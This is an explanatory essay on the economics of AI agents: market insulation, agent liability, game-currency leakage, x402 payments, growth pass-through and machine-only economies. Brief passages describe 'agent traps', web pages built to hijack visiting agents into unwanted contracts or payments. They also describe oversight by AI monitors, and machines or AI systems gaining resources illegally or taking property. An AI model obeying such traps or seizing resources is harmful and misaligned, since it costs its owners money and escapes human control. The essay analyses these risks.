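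Agents could cause more damage if they ordered real goods. Hadfield and Koh point out that many firms may use copies of the same agent, which would all make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 firms each have an agent that orders steel, and on any day each agent has a 1 per cent chance of ordering twice what it needs. If the errors are independent, about 100 agents double their orders each day, and total orders are nearly always between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent too high, which steel mills would hardly notice. If the agents are identical and all fail together, the average error is the same, but orders are correct on 99 days out of 100 and double on the other, giving the mills a sudden false boom.

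People can also cause harm by targeting agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", which are web pages or other material that criminals design to take control of visiting agents. A trapped agent with access to its owner's money might sign a contract or make a payment that the owner never wanted. This is theft in an open market, whereas in a sealed test market it would be a useful finding about the agent's weaknesses.

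### Ways to insulate the agent market

One proposal is to give agents a separate currency. They would use it to trade among themselves, but would need human supervision to exchange it for ordinary money or for permission to use computers or act in the physical world. Suppose agents hold credits worth $100 million, and the operator allows no more than $1 million of exchanges a day. If a fault doubled everyone's credits overnight, at most $1 million of the false wealth could leave the agent economy on the first day. The same limit would make a user who had honestly earned $5 million wait at least five days for all of the money. Separate currencies for different communities or purposes could also keep a failure in one market from spreading to the rest.

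Tomašev and colleagues also propose several levels of supervision. AI overseers would watch transactions as they happened and flag signs of fraud or instability. Automated judges could then freeze an account or payment while they gathered the records, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Every level would need records that agents couldn't alter. But if the overseers came from the same model as the traders, they might make the same errors.

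Before any wider use, they recommend small trials with defined tasks, such as running a university's power grid, managing a city's delivery vehicles or dividing irrigation water between farms. Most of these proposals are untested. They also accept that insulation can only be partial and will depend on the share of economic activity that passes through the agent market. A separate currency would offer little protection to a country whose hospitals and factories relied daily on the agents' services.

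### Who pays when an agent breaks a contract?

If an agent orders 5,000 chairs and its owner refuses to accept them, the furniture maker needs to know whose agent it was, whether the order was binding and whom to sue. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents lack the institutions that settle such questions for people and companies. Legal identity had to be invented for people and companies too. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people in the fourth century BC, partly so that it could tax them, and modern companies must register before they can use the courts.

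Governments could require every agent to have a registered owner who is liable for everything it does. That would protect the furniture maker, but courts are usually reluctant to hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Employers are also responsible only for what the person acting for them had, or seemed to have, authority to do. An instruction such as "make $1 million" leaves the limits of an agent's authority very unclear.

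The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, as the law already treats a company. The furniture maker could then sue the agent itself, but would gain nothing unless the agent had assets a court could seize. Tomašev and colleagues would extend the idea to groups of agents that act together, so a court wouldn't have to find out which one caused the harm.

Agents would also need records of their past conduct, so that traders could check a stranger's history and rely less on trust. Hadfield and Koh note that with permanent records, one accidental breach could exclude an agent for good, and buyers might crowd towards a few agents with long histories. For work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, they suggest something like a professional licence, or a rule that agents trade only on approved platforms.

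Such institutions would let governments control the boundary by suspending licences or cancelling registrations. They would also make it safer for people to trade with agents, which would probably increase traffic across the boundary.

### Could game companies keep their money inside the game?

Online games are the best available test of whether anyone can seal a virtual market off from the physical economy, because their publishers write the rules, record every transaction and can expel anyone who disobeys. The European Central Bank's *Virtual currency schemes* (2012) sorts virtual currencies by their links to ordinary money.

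| Class | Can users buy it with ordinary money? | Can they sell it back? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | Gold in the game World of Warcraft |
| One-way | Yes | No | Facebook Credits, at 10 US cents each |
| Two-way | Yes | Yes | Linden Dollars, in the virtual world Second Life |

The table gives the official rules, which players often broke. World of Warcraft's publisher forbade the sale of the game's gold for real money, but a black market existed. According to infoDev, the buyer in such a sale pays through an ordinary website, then the two players meet in the game and the seller hands over the goods. Inside the game, the handover looks much like a gift. The publisher could stop it by banning all gifts and trade between players, but trade is part of what makes the game worth playing.

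infoDev estimated that unauthorised and other second-hand trade in game goods came to about $3.0 billion in 2009, and that about one player in four took part. The total looks too low by infoDev's own method. For Europe, North America and Japan, it lists 30 million players, of whom 22 per cent spent an average of $369. That comes to $2.4 billion, but infoDev's table gives $578 million, which is the result of using the $87.50 that Chinese players spent. Correcting this raises the world total to about $4.9 billion. Both totals rely on players' reports of their own spending, so they are rough, but the trade was clearly large. Many publishers responded by selling game goods themselves, which took business from the black market by opening the boundary.

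Second Life officially let users exchange its currency for real money and back. Ginko Financial, a bank inside the game, offered interest of up to 69.7 per cent a year and collapsed in August 2007, costing its depositors about $750,000 in real money. The company that ran Second Life then banned anyone from offering interest without proof of government registration or a financial charter. The ECB judged that virtual currencies could not threaten financial stability at the time because they were small and had few links to the wider economy, but warned that this could change if their use grew.

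In China, a virtual currency spread into ordinary trade. The internet company Tencent sold Q-coins for yuan at a fixed rate so that customers could pay for its online services. People began using them to pay one another, and some shops accepted them for other goods. Players could also turn points from several games into Q-coins, then sell the coins for yuan on the black market. According to the ECB, the trade reached several billion yuan a year.

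In June 2009 the Chinese government ruled that virtual currency could buy only virtual goods and services, and barred minors from buying it (Remo, 2009, *Chinese Government Limits Virtual Currency Trading*). Players might still have been able to sell game equipment, because it didn't count as virtual currency, according to a China Daily report cited in Boing Boing's *Gold farming, real money trades banned in China* (2009). Seventeen months later, fourteen government bodies issued a notice that again told game companies not to let virtual currency buy real goods, according to Marbridge Daily's *Chinese Government Issues Virtual Currency Regulations* (2010). The repetition suggests that some people were ignoring the rule, though governments also repeat rules for other reasons. infoDev's estimate of $1.5 billion for Chinese trade in game goods covers the year of the ban, so it can't show whether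 the ban worked.

A government can probably stop large shops from accepting a virtual currency, since it can inspect and fine them, but private deals are much harder to stop. Agent markets would be harder to seal off than games, because computing time and software are valuable almost everywhere, while a magic sword is useless outside its game. But an agent market doesn't need to be fun, so its operator could impose restrictions that game players would never accept.

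### Payments between agents in 2026

Agents often need to buy very small things, such as one search or a single page of data, and cards suit these purchases poorly because of their fixed fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the standard American fee at Stripe, a payment company, as 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a five-cent purchase would be about six times the price.

The most widely used alternative is x402, a payment method launched in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with the web code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the transaction fee. The facilitator doesn't check that the seller delivered anything. *A402* (2026) proposes tying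 each payment to delivery of the service.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for such payments. *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German article from wallstreet-online about the same count, reports that 87 per cent of the payments were for ten cents or less. It says agents buy computing power, current web data, programming tools and the services of other AI models, among other things.

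The number of payments is a poor measure of real trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. In 21 per cent of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of wallets that appeared to be connected. Some of those groups may be honest companies moving money between their own accounts, but such transfers are not sales to outsiders.

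Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 to an identifiable service outside the payer's group. At most $20.3 million was genuine trade. They calculate that anyone could have produced all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in blockchain fees, which the facilitators would have paid. The supply of services was also thin. An official catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these led to only 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

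Chainalysis also found that the typical delay between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers may now be setting up wallets specifically for agents, but a program that created wallets to inflate the count would produce the same pattern.

Even the upper limit of $20.3 million, annualized, is about one six-thousandth of what American AI services earned in 2025. But agents can trade a great deal without paying each other this way. Agents inside one company can exchange work without payment, and many others use services their owner pays for monthly.

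Agents also buy goods for people. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a commercial forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail purchases this year. But in a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, 67 per cent of respondents said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without checking it first.

Retailers are setting their own rules for purchases by AI agents. Walmart lets customers limit an agent's spending to $50, $100 or $200, while Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. OpenAI has launched a wallet that lets ChatGPT pay at retailers' checkouts.

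## How much does leakage change growth in the physical economy?

Leakage affects physical growth only if it changes how much people, farms and factories can produce. Pass-through measures this effect as the percentage change in physical output caused by a 1 per cent change in virtual output. If pass-through is 0.01, doubling virtual output raises physical output by about 0.7 per cent.

Physical growth also helps the virtual economy, because it supplies chips and power. Two equations show how the effects combine. They are only an illustration, and the numbers in them are invented:

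*v* = *a* + *b* × *p*

*p* = *c* + *e* × *v*

Here *v* is the growth rate of the virtual economy and *p* that of the physical economy. The virtual economy would grow at rate *a* if the physical economy stood still, mostly through better algorithms, and each point of physical growth adds *b* points to virtual growth. The physical economy would grow at rate *c* without any help from the virtual one, and *e* is pass-through. Putting one equation into the other gives

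*p* = (*c* + *e* × *a*) ÷ (1 − *b* × *e*)

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.02 a year, all continuously compounded. Virtual output then doubles about every four months. With no pass-through, the physical economy grows by 2 per cent a year and takes 35 years to double. With pass-through of 0.01, it grows by about 4 per cent a year and doubles in 17 years. With pass-through of 0.1, it grows by about 24 per cent a year and doubles in less than three years.

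| Pass-through *e* | Physical growth if *a* = 1 | if *a* = 2 | if *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

Raising pass-through from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about two percentage points to physical growth. Raising *a* from 2 to 4 has nearly the same effect, because physical growth depends mainly on the product of the two numbers, but it requires virtual output to double every two months instead of every four. Pass-through also has much more room to change. It could plausibly rise tenfold if AI began to do physical work as well as office work, whereas a tenfold rise in *a* would make the virtual economy double every 13 days.

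The term *b* × *e* measures feedback. Faster physical growth brings more chips, which raise virtual output, which raises physical output again. When *b* × *e* is 0.01, this feedback adds only a hundredth to physical growth. At 0.5 it doubles physical growth, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. When *b* × *e* reaches one, each round of feedback is as large as the one before, so no steady growth rate satisfies both equations and growth keeps accelerating. Long before that, the physical economy would reach the limit on how quickly machines can make more machines. The equations also ignore delays, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

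### Estimates of pass-through

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI added at most 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Dividing these figures by the growth rate of real AI GDP, 330 percent a year continuously compounded, gives a pass-through of at most 0.006 in 2024 and 0.012 in 2025. The second figure is close to the 0.01 in the illustration.

The real effect was probably much smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But they think large and lasting effects are likely.

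Forecasts differ by a factor of 30. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three papers that use similar formulas. Each paper multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating, the saving on each automated task, and labour's share of income. The result is the gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). The last column below divides that gain by the recent growth rate of AI GDP.

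| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Implied pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Korinek, Jones and others (2026), modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| The same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.0015 |
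| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.10 | 0.006 |

The last column is rough. If virtual growth slowed to half its recent rate, the same forecasts would imply twice the pass-through. Higher productivity also tends to attract investment, which would raise output further.

The growth rate of AI output doesn't appear in these formulas. It could matter by increasing the cost saving on each task, but that saving can't exceed 100 per cent. With Acemoglu's other figures, AI that cost nothing would raise productivity by only about 2.5 per cent over ten years. The forecasts differ mainly in their estimates of how many tasks AI will reach.

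Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer user now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, while American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year. Even if computers had caused all of that growth, pass-through would have been only about 0.05. The number of computers has also grown, so the true figure must be lower.

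*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), attributes about half of American labour productivity growth to the production and use of software. Industries that produce software make up about 6 per cent of the economy outside farming, but they contributed more than 40 per cent of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity. Because that contribution arose inside the software industry, it is weak evidence of how much the rest of the economy gained.

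Spending on data centres also raises GDP, but it isn't pass-through. *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American growth next year, or 0.2 points without semiconductors. Data centres are physical output made for the virtual economy. Building them doesn't make a farm or a hospital more productive, and their contribution to growth would shrink if construction slowed. Countries that import their equipment don't get this temporary boost. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that Canada imports 75 per cent of its computer equipment for AI, and that the effect on its GDP has been neutral.

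### Tools and agents

All these estimates concern AI that people use as a tool, or something close to it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares such an economy with one in which AI agents can completely replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the one with AI tools. The tools add only about 0.2 points to ordinary growth. In the two-equation illustration, raising pass-through by about 0.02 would produce the same 3.8-point gain.

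The median difference is 2.6 points, smaller than the average because a few simulations with explosive growth pull the average up. Those simulations probably also explain why the agent economy ends up at least three times as large, since a steady lead of 3.8 points would only slightly more than double its relative size in 20 years. The lead is greatest where agents take over research, reaching 25 points or more by 2045 when they make up at least 90 per cent of researchers. In about 2 per cent of simulations, the economy of tools grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of compute.

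The comparison shows how much might depend on whether AI can replace people, but not how likely it is that AI can. Sytsma's model ties the economy of tools to human population growth, so that economy almost has to fall behind. The model also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing.

### Tasks that nobody can skip

Economists who expect low pass-through usually point to weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the type of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

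A formula from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, shows how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *k* of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *s*, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *k*))^(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With *s* at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, at about a third of the economy. With *s* at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19 per cent.

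The result is very sensitive to *s*. When *s* is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple output. At one or above, the gain has no limit. The sales data for AI services suggested an elasticity of around one, but those sales include AI that replaces people within a task. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity instead measures the extent to which doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another.

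The formula also implies that pass-through can't stay constant. The next table extends the formula to an AI workforce that starts small and grows, assuming that each unit of AI work is a perfect substitute for one unit of human cognitive work and that people stay in their jobs. In the top row, AI does about 1/64 as much cognitive work as people do, which is close to the ratio of American spending on AI services in 2025 to a third of GDP.

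| AI's cognitive work compared with people's | Output compared with no AI | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | +0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1/8 | +3.6% | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | +10% | 0.05 |
| The same | +14% | 0.045 |
| 4 times | +18% | 0.009 |
| 16 times | +19% | 0.0006 |

Pass-through rises about tenfold as AI spreads through office work, then falls almost to zero once thinking is plentiful and everything else is scarce. The table covers ten doublings of AI's useful work, which would take just under six years if that work doubled every seven months, as compute recently did. There would be a burst of growth, and someone who measured pass-through in the middle of it could badly overestimate the growth that followed.

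Assuming that people stay in their jobs understates the gains. Suppose manual work also accounts for a third of costs, and every office worker moves into a manual job and does it as well as the people already there. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Most office workers would need time to retrain, so the gain would probably lie between those figures for some years.

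Weak links also make losses larger than gains. With *s* at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by about 0.9 per cent, but losing nine-tenths of existing software would halve output. Jones similarly argues that automation has to strengthen nearly every link before growth speeds up, whereas an attacker with a powerful AI needs to break only one, such as the financial system. Leakage could therefore do serious harm while its benefits are still small.

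### Does growth need every task?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing without either.

Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding and housing people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include literature, crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. People would miss supplementary work, but factories could keep multiplying without more of it.

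Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people may have to do for decades, including playing professional sport, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. If machines took over 95 per cent of tasks, with *s* at 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Under Restrepo's definitions, the effect on growth depends on which tasks remain, since an economy can double many times without more footballers but can hardly do so without more electricians.

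Restrepo accepts that the dividing line is often uncertain. For example, a country with ten times as many factories would have more contracts and disputes, so a fixed number of judges might well limit its growth.

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work and that compute will grow without limit. It then makes sense to automate every bottleneck, because any left to people would hold back the rest. At that point, output depends on the sum of compute and human labour, with labour measured by the compute needed to replace it. If compute equals a third of human labour, doubling it raises output by a quarter, so pass-through is 0.25. If compute equals nine times human labour, pass-through is 0.9. As compute grows further, pass-through approaches one.

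That is the case of *b* = 1, in which the two equations have no steady solution. If AI also does scientific research, output in Restrepo's model grows even faster than compute. Growth still doesn't explode, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't model chip production. "Compute" in the model can also include the energy and machines that AI needs for physical work. The model therefore shows how automation could raise pass-through to one, but not how soon anyone could build the machines.

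How quickly pass-through rises depends on whether compute or better algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and pass-through rises gradually. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are scarce, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and pass-through could rise in jumps.

### Experiments, rules and reorganisation

Even when AI can do a task, it may have to wait for something that takes time. In the drug example, designing the drug instantly would shorten the whole process by only about 1 per cent. Sytsma notes that real-world experiments could slow down even superintelligent researchers.

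In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They use medicine as an example. Many people who expect superintelligence to transform everything predict rapid cures for nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but treat this as a problem to work on. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and how regulators might change their procedures.

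If they are right, pass-through is partly a political choice. A regulator that cut a year from drug approval would speed up every new drug, including those designed by people. But some delays protect patients, and a faster trial that missed a dangerous side effect could do more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues find other obstacles harder to justify, such as resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

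Firms also have to reorganise. Suppose an insurance clerk takes two hours to assess a claim, which then waits ten days for three managers to approve it. An AI agent might assess the claim in a minute, but the customer would still wait ten days for approval. To pay claims the same afternoon, the insurer would need new rules about who may approve what, and probably fewer managers.

Economist Joël Blit told Global News that firms usually begin by fitting a new technology into an old routine, which raises productivity only slightly. Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its stock better, while Amazon used it to reinvent bookselling. Bontadini and colleagues call the investment in new routines, training and supplier relationships "organisational capital". In their framework, AI gets cheaper on its own, but firms can't use it productively until they have built this capital. They suggest that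 AI may eventually do some of the coordinating, which would shorten the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) said that American factories finished switching to electric power only in the 1940s, about six decades after the first power stations opened. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* similarly notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data because businesses had to adapt first.

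These precedents are useful but may overstate the delay. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy machines and often rebuild the factory, whereas an office can start using an AI agent the same day. New firms can also organise around AI from the start. But reorganisation still involves persuading people to give up jobs and authority, and cheaper software does little to make that easier.

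### Could robots and automated laboratories raise pass-through?

The best reason to expect higher pass-through is that AI may stop depending on people to do physical work. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that AI could replace people first in office work and eventually, with more capable robots, in physical work. Robots would prevent the sharp fall in pass-through in the lower rows of the table on cognitive work, because AI would no longer be confined to a third of the economy.

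Better software can improve existing robots quickly, but robots do only a small part of the world's physical work, and building more of them requires factories. Suppose robots do 0.1 per cent of physical work today. They would reach 10 per cent in about 40 years if their number doubled every six years, as the world's stock last did, and in less than seven years if it doubled every year. So robots could raise pass-through greatly, but only as fast as the physical economy could build them.

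An automated laboratory uses robots to prepare samples, run experiments and record results, while AI chooses what to try next. If it works around the clock, it has 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it could run about four times as many experiments with the same equipment. In the drug example, laboratory tests might then take four months instead of 18. Trials in people would take as long as before, so the whole process would be about an eighth shorter.

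The gain would be larger for materials, which don't need human trials. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible alloys and each takes a week to test. Testing them all would take 100 weeks on ten benches, or ten weeks on 100 automated benches. But if the company needs 20 rounds of testing and has to learn from each round before designing the next, the work takes 20 weeks however many benches it has. AI could reduce the number of rounds by learning more from each one, but it couldn't speed up the aging of the metal during a test.

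Such a laboratory also needs an AI that can choose good experiments. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers agents produced. Many experiments in materials science have a clear goal, such as a stronger alloy, so automated laboratories might succeed at these well before they could direct a whole field of research.

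### How soon could growth speed up?

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, automation continues much as it has since 1950. Growth rises very slowly, to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, growth becomes explosive before 2060, once machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

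Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), supports this, finding that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how quickly AI will improve.

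In the two-equation illustration, experts would therefore disagree more about *e* than about *a*. With *a* still at 2, Jones and Tonetti's faster future in 2040 corresponds to a pass-through of about 0.03, and growth of 30 per cent corresponds to one of about 0.11. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound on the pass-through for 2025 was 0.012.

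## Could a virtual economy keep growing without human customers?

Most output ends up with a person who wants it. A mill makes steel, a factory turns the steel into a car, and someone drives the car to work. If AI did most jobs and wages mostly disappeared, many people could no longer afford cars, and the mill might have no reason to make more steel.

Martin Ford, who writes about automation, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that an economy of mass production would have to decline once machines replaced workers, because workers are also the customers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes Ford and illustrates the argument with an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines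 could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

The usual reply is that firms are customers too. A robot maker, for example, can buy steel from a mill that buys its robots. When a firm buys a machine to expand, national accounts record the purchase as investment, which is part of GDP just as groceries are. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) divides American GDP in 2018 into 68 per cent absorbed by people through consumption, 18 per cent absorbed by machines through investment, and 17 per cent government spending, which serves both. (The total exceeds 100 per cent because Americans imported more than they exported.) Without human customers, the machines' share would have to rise to 100 per cent. The split is rough, because investment includes new houses and leaves out most of what firms spend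 on computing, which counts as a running cost.

The owners on Imas's island could keep their machines busy by having them build more machines, but the owners already have more than they can use. Firms' purchases can replace people's purchases only if somebody wants the economy to expand.

### Steel for robots, robots for steel

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines two companies, one that uses mining robots to produce steel and another that uses steel to make mining robots. They could keep trading and growing even if no one else wanted steel or robots. If their machines were as productive as those in the earlier steel example, the two companies would grow by 50 per cent a year.

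Alexander describes how an economy could lose its human customers in small steps. A company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI. An automated fund buys its shares. The batteries, which used to go into family cars, now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each step could make business sense, but by the end nobody outside this loop of automated companies gets anything from it.

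Korinek's 2018 model, in which machines absorb output just as humans do, leads to a similar conclusion. Its "absorption frontier" shows every combination of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain. If machines are unproductive, more of them means fewer people, because both need land and energy. If they are productive enough, more machines can support more people, up to a point. Which combination the economy settles at depends on who controls resources. Machines could gain resources legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, as computer viruses already do.

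AI agents can't multiply without chips and electricity. As long as people own the power stations and chip factories, agents have to offer something that people want, either directly or through other firms. The virtual economy could do without human customers only if its suppliers could too, for example if robots ran the mines and factories and their owners took payment in compute or more robots. A machine-only economy would therefore have to include an automated part of the physical economy.

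A virtual economy without human customers would grow faster than one that also served people. Suppose that $100 of machines produce $20 of new machines a year, after repairs. If all the new machines are put to use, the stock grows by 20 per cent a year, which is this economy's von Neumann rate. If people take $5 of the output as food and holidays, this leakage reduces growth to 15 per cent. After 20 years of continuous compounding, the first economy is 55 times its original size and the second is 20 times.

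This is true only once machines can do all the work. Until then, meals keep workers alive and schooling makes them more productive, so some of what leaves the loop returns as labor.

### What happens to people's share

In Restrepo's model, once machines can do all the work, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero as compute grows, so people as a group have to live on what they own. Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (August 2026) gives a simple rule for how their share of total wealth then changes.

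Suppose wealth earns a return *r*, and people spend a fraction *c* of theirs each year. Their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. If the whole economy's wealth grows at *g*, people's share of it changes at the rate

*r* − *c* − *g*

When *r* equals *g*, the share shrinks at rate *c*. In an economy that reinvests everything, *r* and *g* are equal because capital grows at its rate of return.

However, people's spending lowers *g*, so *g* can't quite equal *r* while people own much of the economy. An exact result comes from comparing people's wealth with that of owners who reinvest everything. The reinvestors' wealth grows at *r* and people's grows at *r* − *c*, so the ratio of people's wealth to the reinvestors' falls at rate *c*, whatever the value of *r*.

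In the next table, people and a group of automated firms that nobody owns start with $100 trillion each. Both earn 20 per cent a year, continuously compounded. The firms reinvest everything, while people spend 5 per cent of their wealth a year.

| Year | People's wealth | Firms' wealth | People's share | People's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100tn | $100tn | 50% | $5tn |
| 10 | $448tn | $739tn | 38% | $22tn |
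| 20 | $2,009tn | $5,460tn | 27% | $100tn |
| 50 | $181,000tn | $2,200,000tn | 8% | $9,000tn |

After 50 years people own a much smaller share of the economy, though nobody has taken anything from them, and they spend 1,800 times as much as at the start. Their spending keeps rising as long as *r* is greater than *c*.

But spending 1,800 times as much buys 1,800 times as much only if machines can produce more of what people are buying. For things in fixed supply, such as land, people's share of total wealth matters more than the amount they have. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, people's yearly spending would buy 46 per cent less land after 20 years, even though they would be spending 20 times as much money.

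Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that if firms want land and energy for other uses, food could become too expensive for people with a minute share of an astronomical GDP to survive. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels in recent famines. The argument is a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought that even such a small share would be a fortune. Korinek's proposed remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income and property rights reserved for humans.

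### Where would the other owners come from?

The rule has no effect if people own everything. Their share then stays at 100 per cent, and their spending only slows growth from 20 per cent to 15. Today people own almost all firms, directly or through pension funds, foundations and governments. Their share can fall only if somebody or something else starts accumulating wealth.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which AI systems build up their own physical capital alongside people. Even if the systems respect human property, the human share of the economy gradually shrinks toward zero. Growth speeds up, but the AI systems capture all the gain.

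Pueyo expects competition between firms to produce the same outcome. A firm funds its growth from what it has left after paying wages, dividends, interest and taxes, so firms that pay people less can grow faster. The fastest-growing firms would have no effective owner or be owned only by other firms, and people who still drew profits from them would be living as parasites. Eventually the only demand left would be firms' demand for investment goods, which in Pueyo's words "would serve no purpose".

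This argument is incomplete because a firm that stops paying dividends still has owners. Reinvesting all its profits may help the firm grow, but it also makes shareholders richer, because their shares rise in value and they can sell some. For the firm to be free of its owners, they would have to give it away, the law would have to let AI systems hold property, or the systems would have to take it. Pueyo's thought experiment also leaves out most political resistance by design, since it assumes governments that exist mainly to serve markets.

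### Who would finance it?

In an objection to his own story, Alexander argues that every company ultimately serves people. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. A rich person could fund a closed loop of companies trading steel and robots, but would have no obvious reason to.

He allows that such a loop might form by accident, and mentions two pricing programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. That loop only raised a price, while a loop of mines and factories would need land, permits and years of funding. Gradual drift seems more likely. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any consumer, and the companies in each layer want something slightly different from those in the layer below, the mine may end up serving nobody very well.

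Owners may also want to expand for reasons that have little to do with consumption. Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Trammell discussed several in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Some people enjoy being rich or want to explore space. Others want political or religious influence, and competition for it can turn into an arms race. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could take his wealth out of Meta as dividends and spend it, but prefers that the company build more data centres.

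Trammell argued that people who never feel they have enough will save more and so, in the long run, own most of the wealth. The ownership rule therefore applies among people too. If most people spend 5 per cent of their wealth a year and a few spend 1 per cent, the majority's wealth relative to the minority's halves every 17 years. Most people's share would shrink even if humans owned the whole economy.

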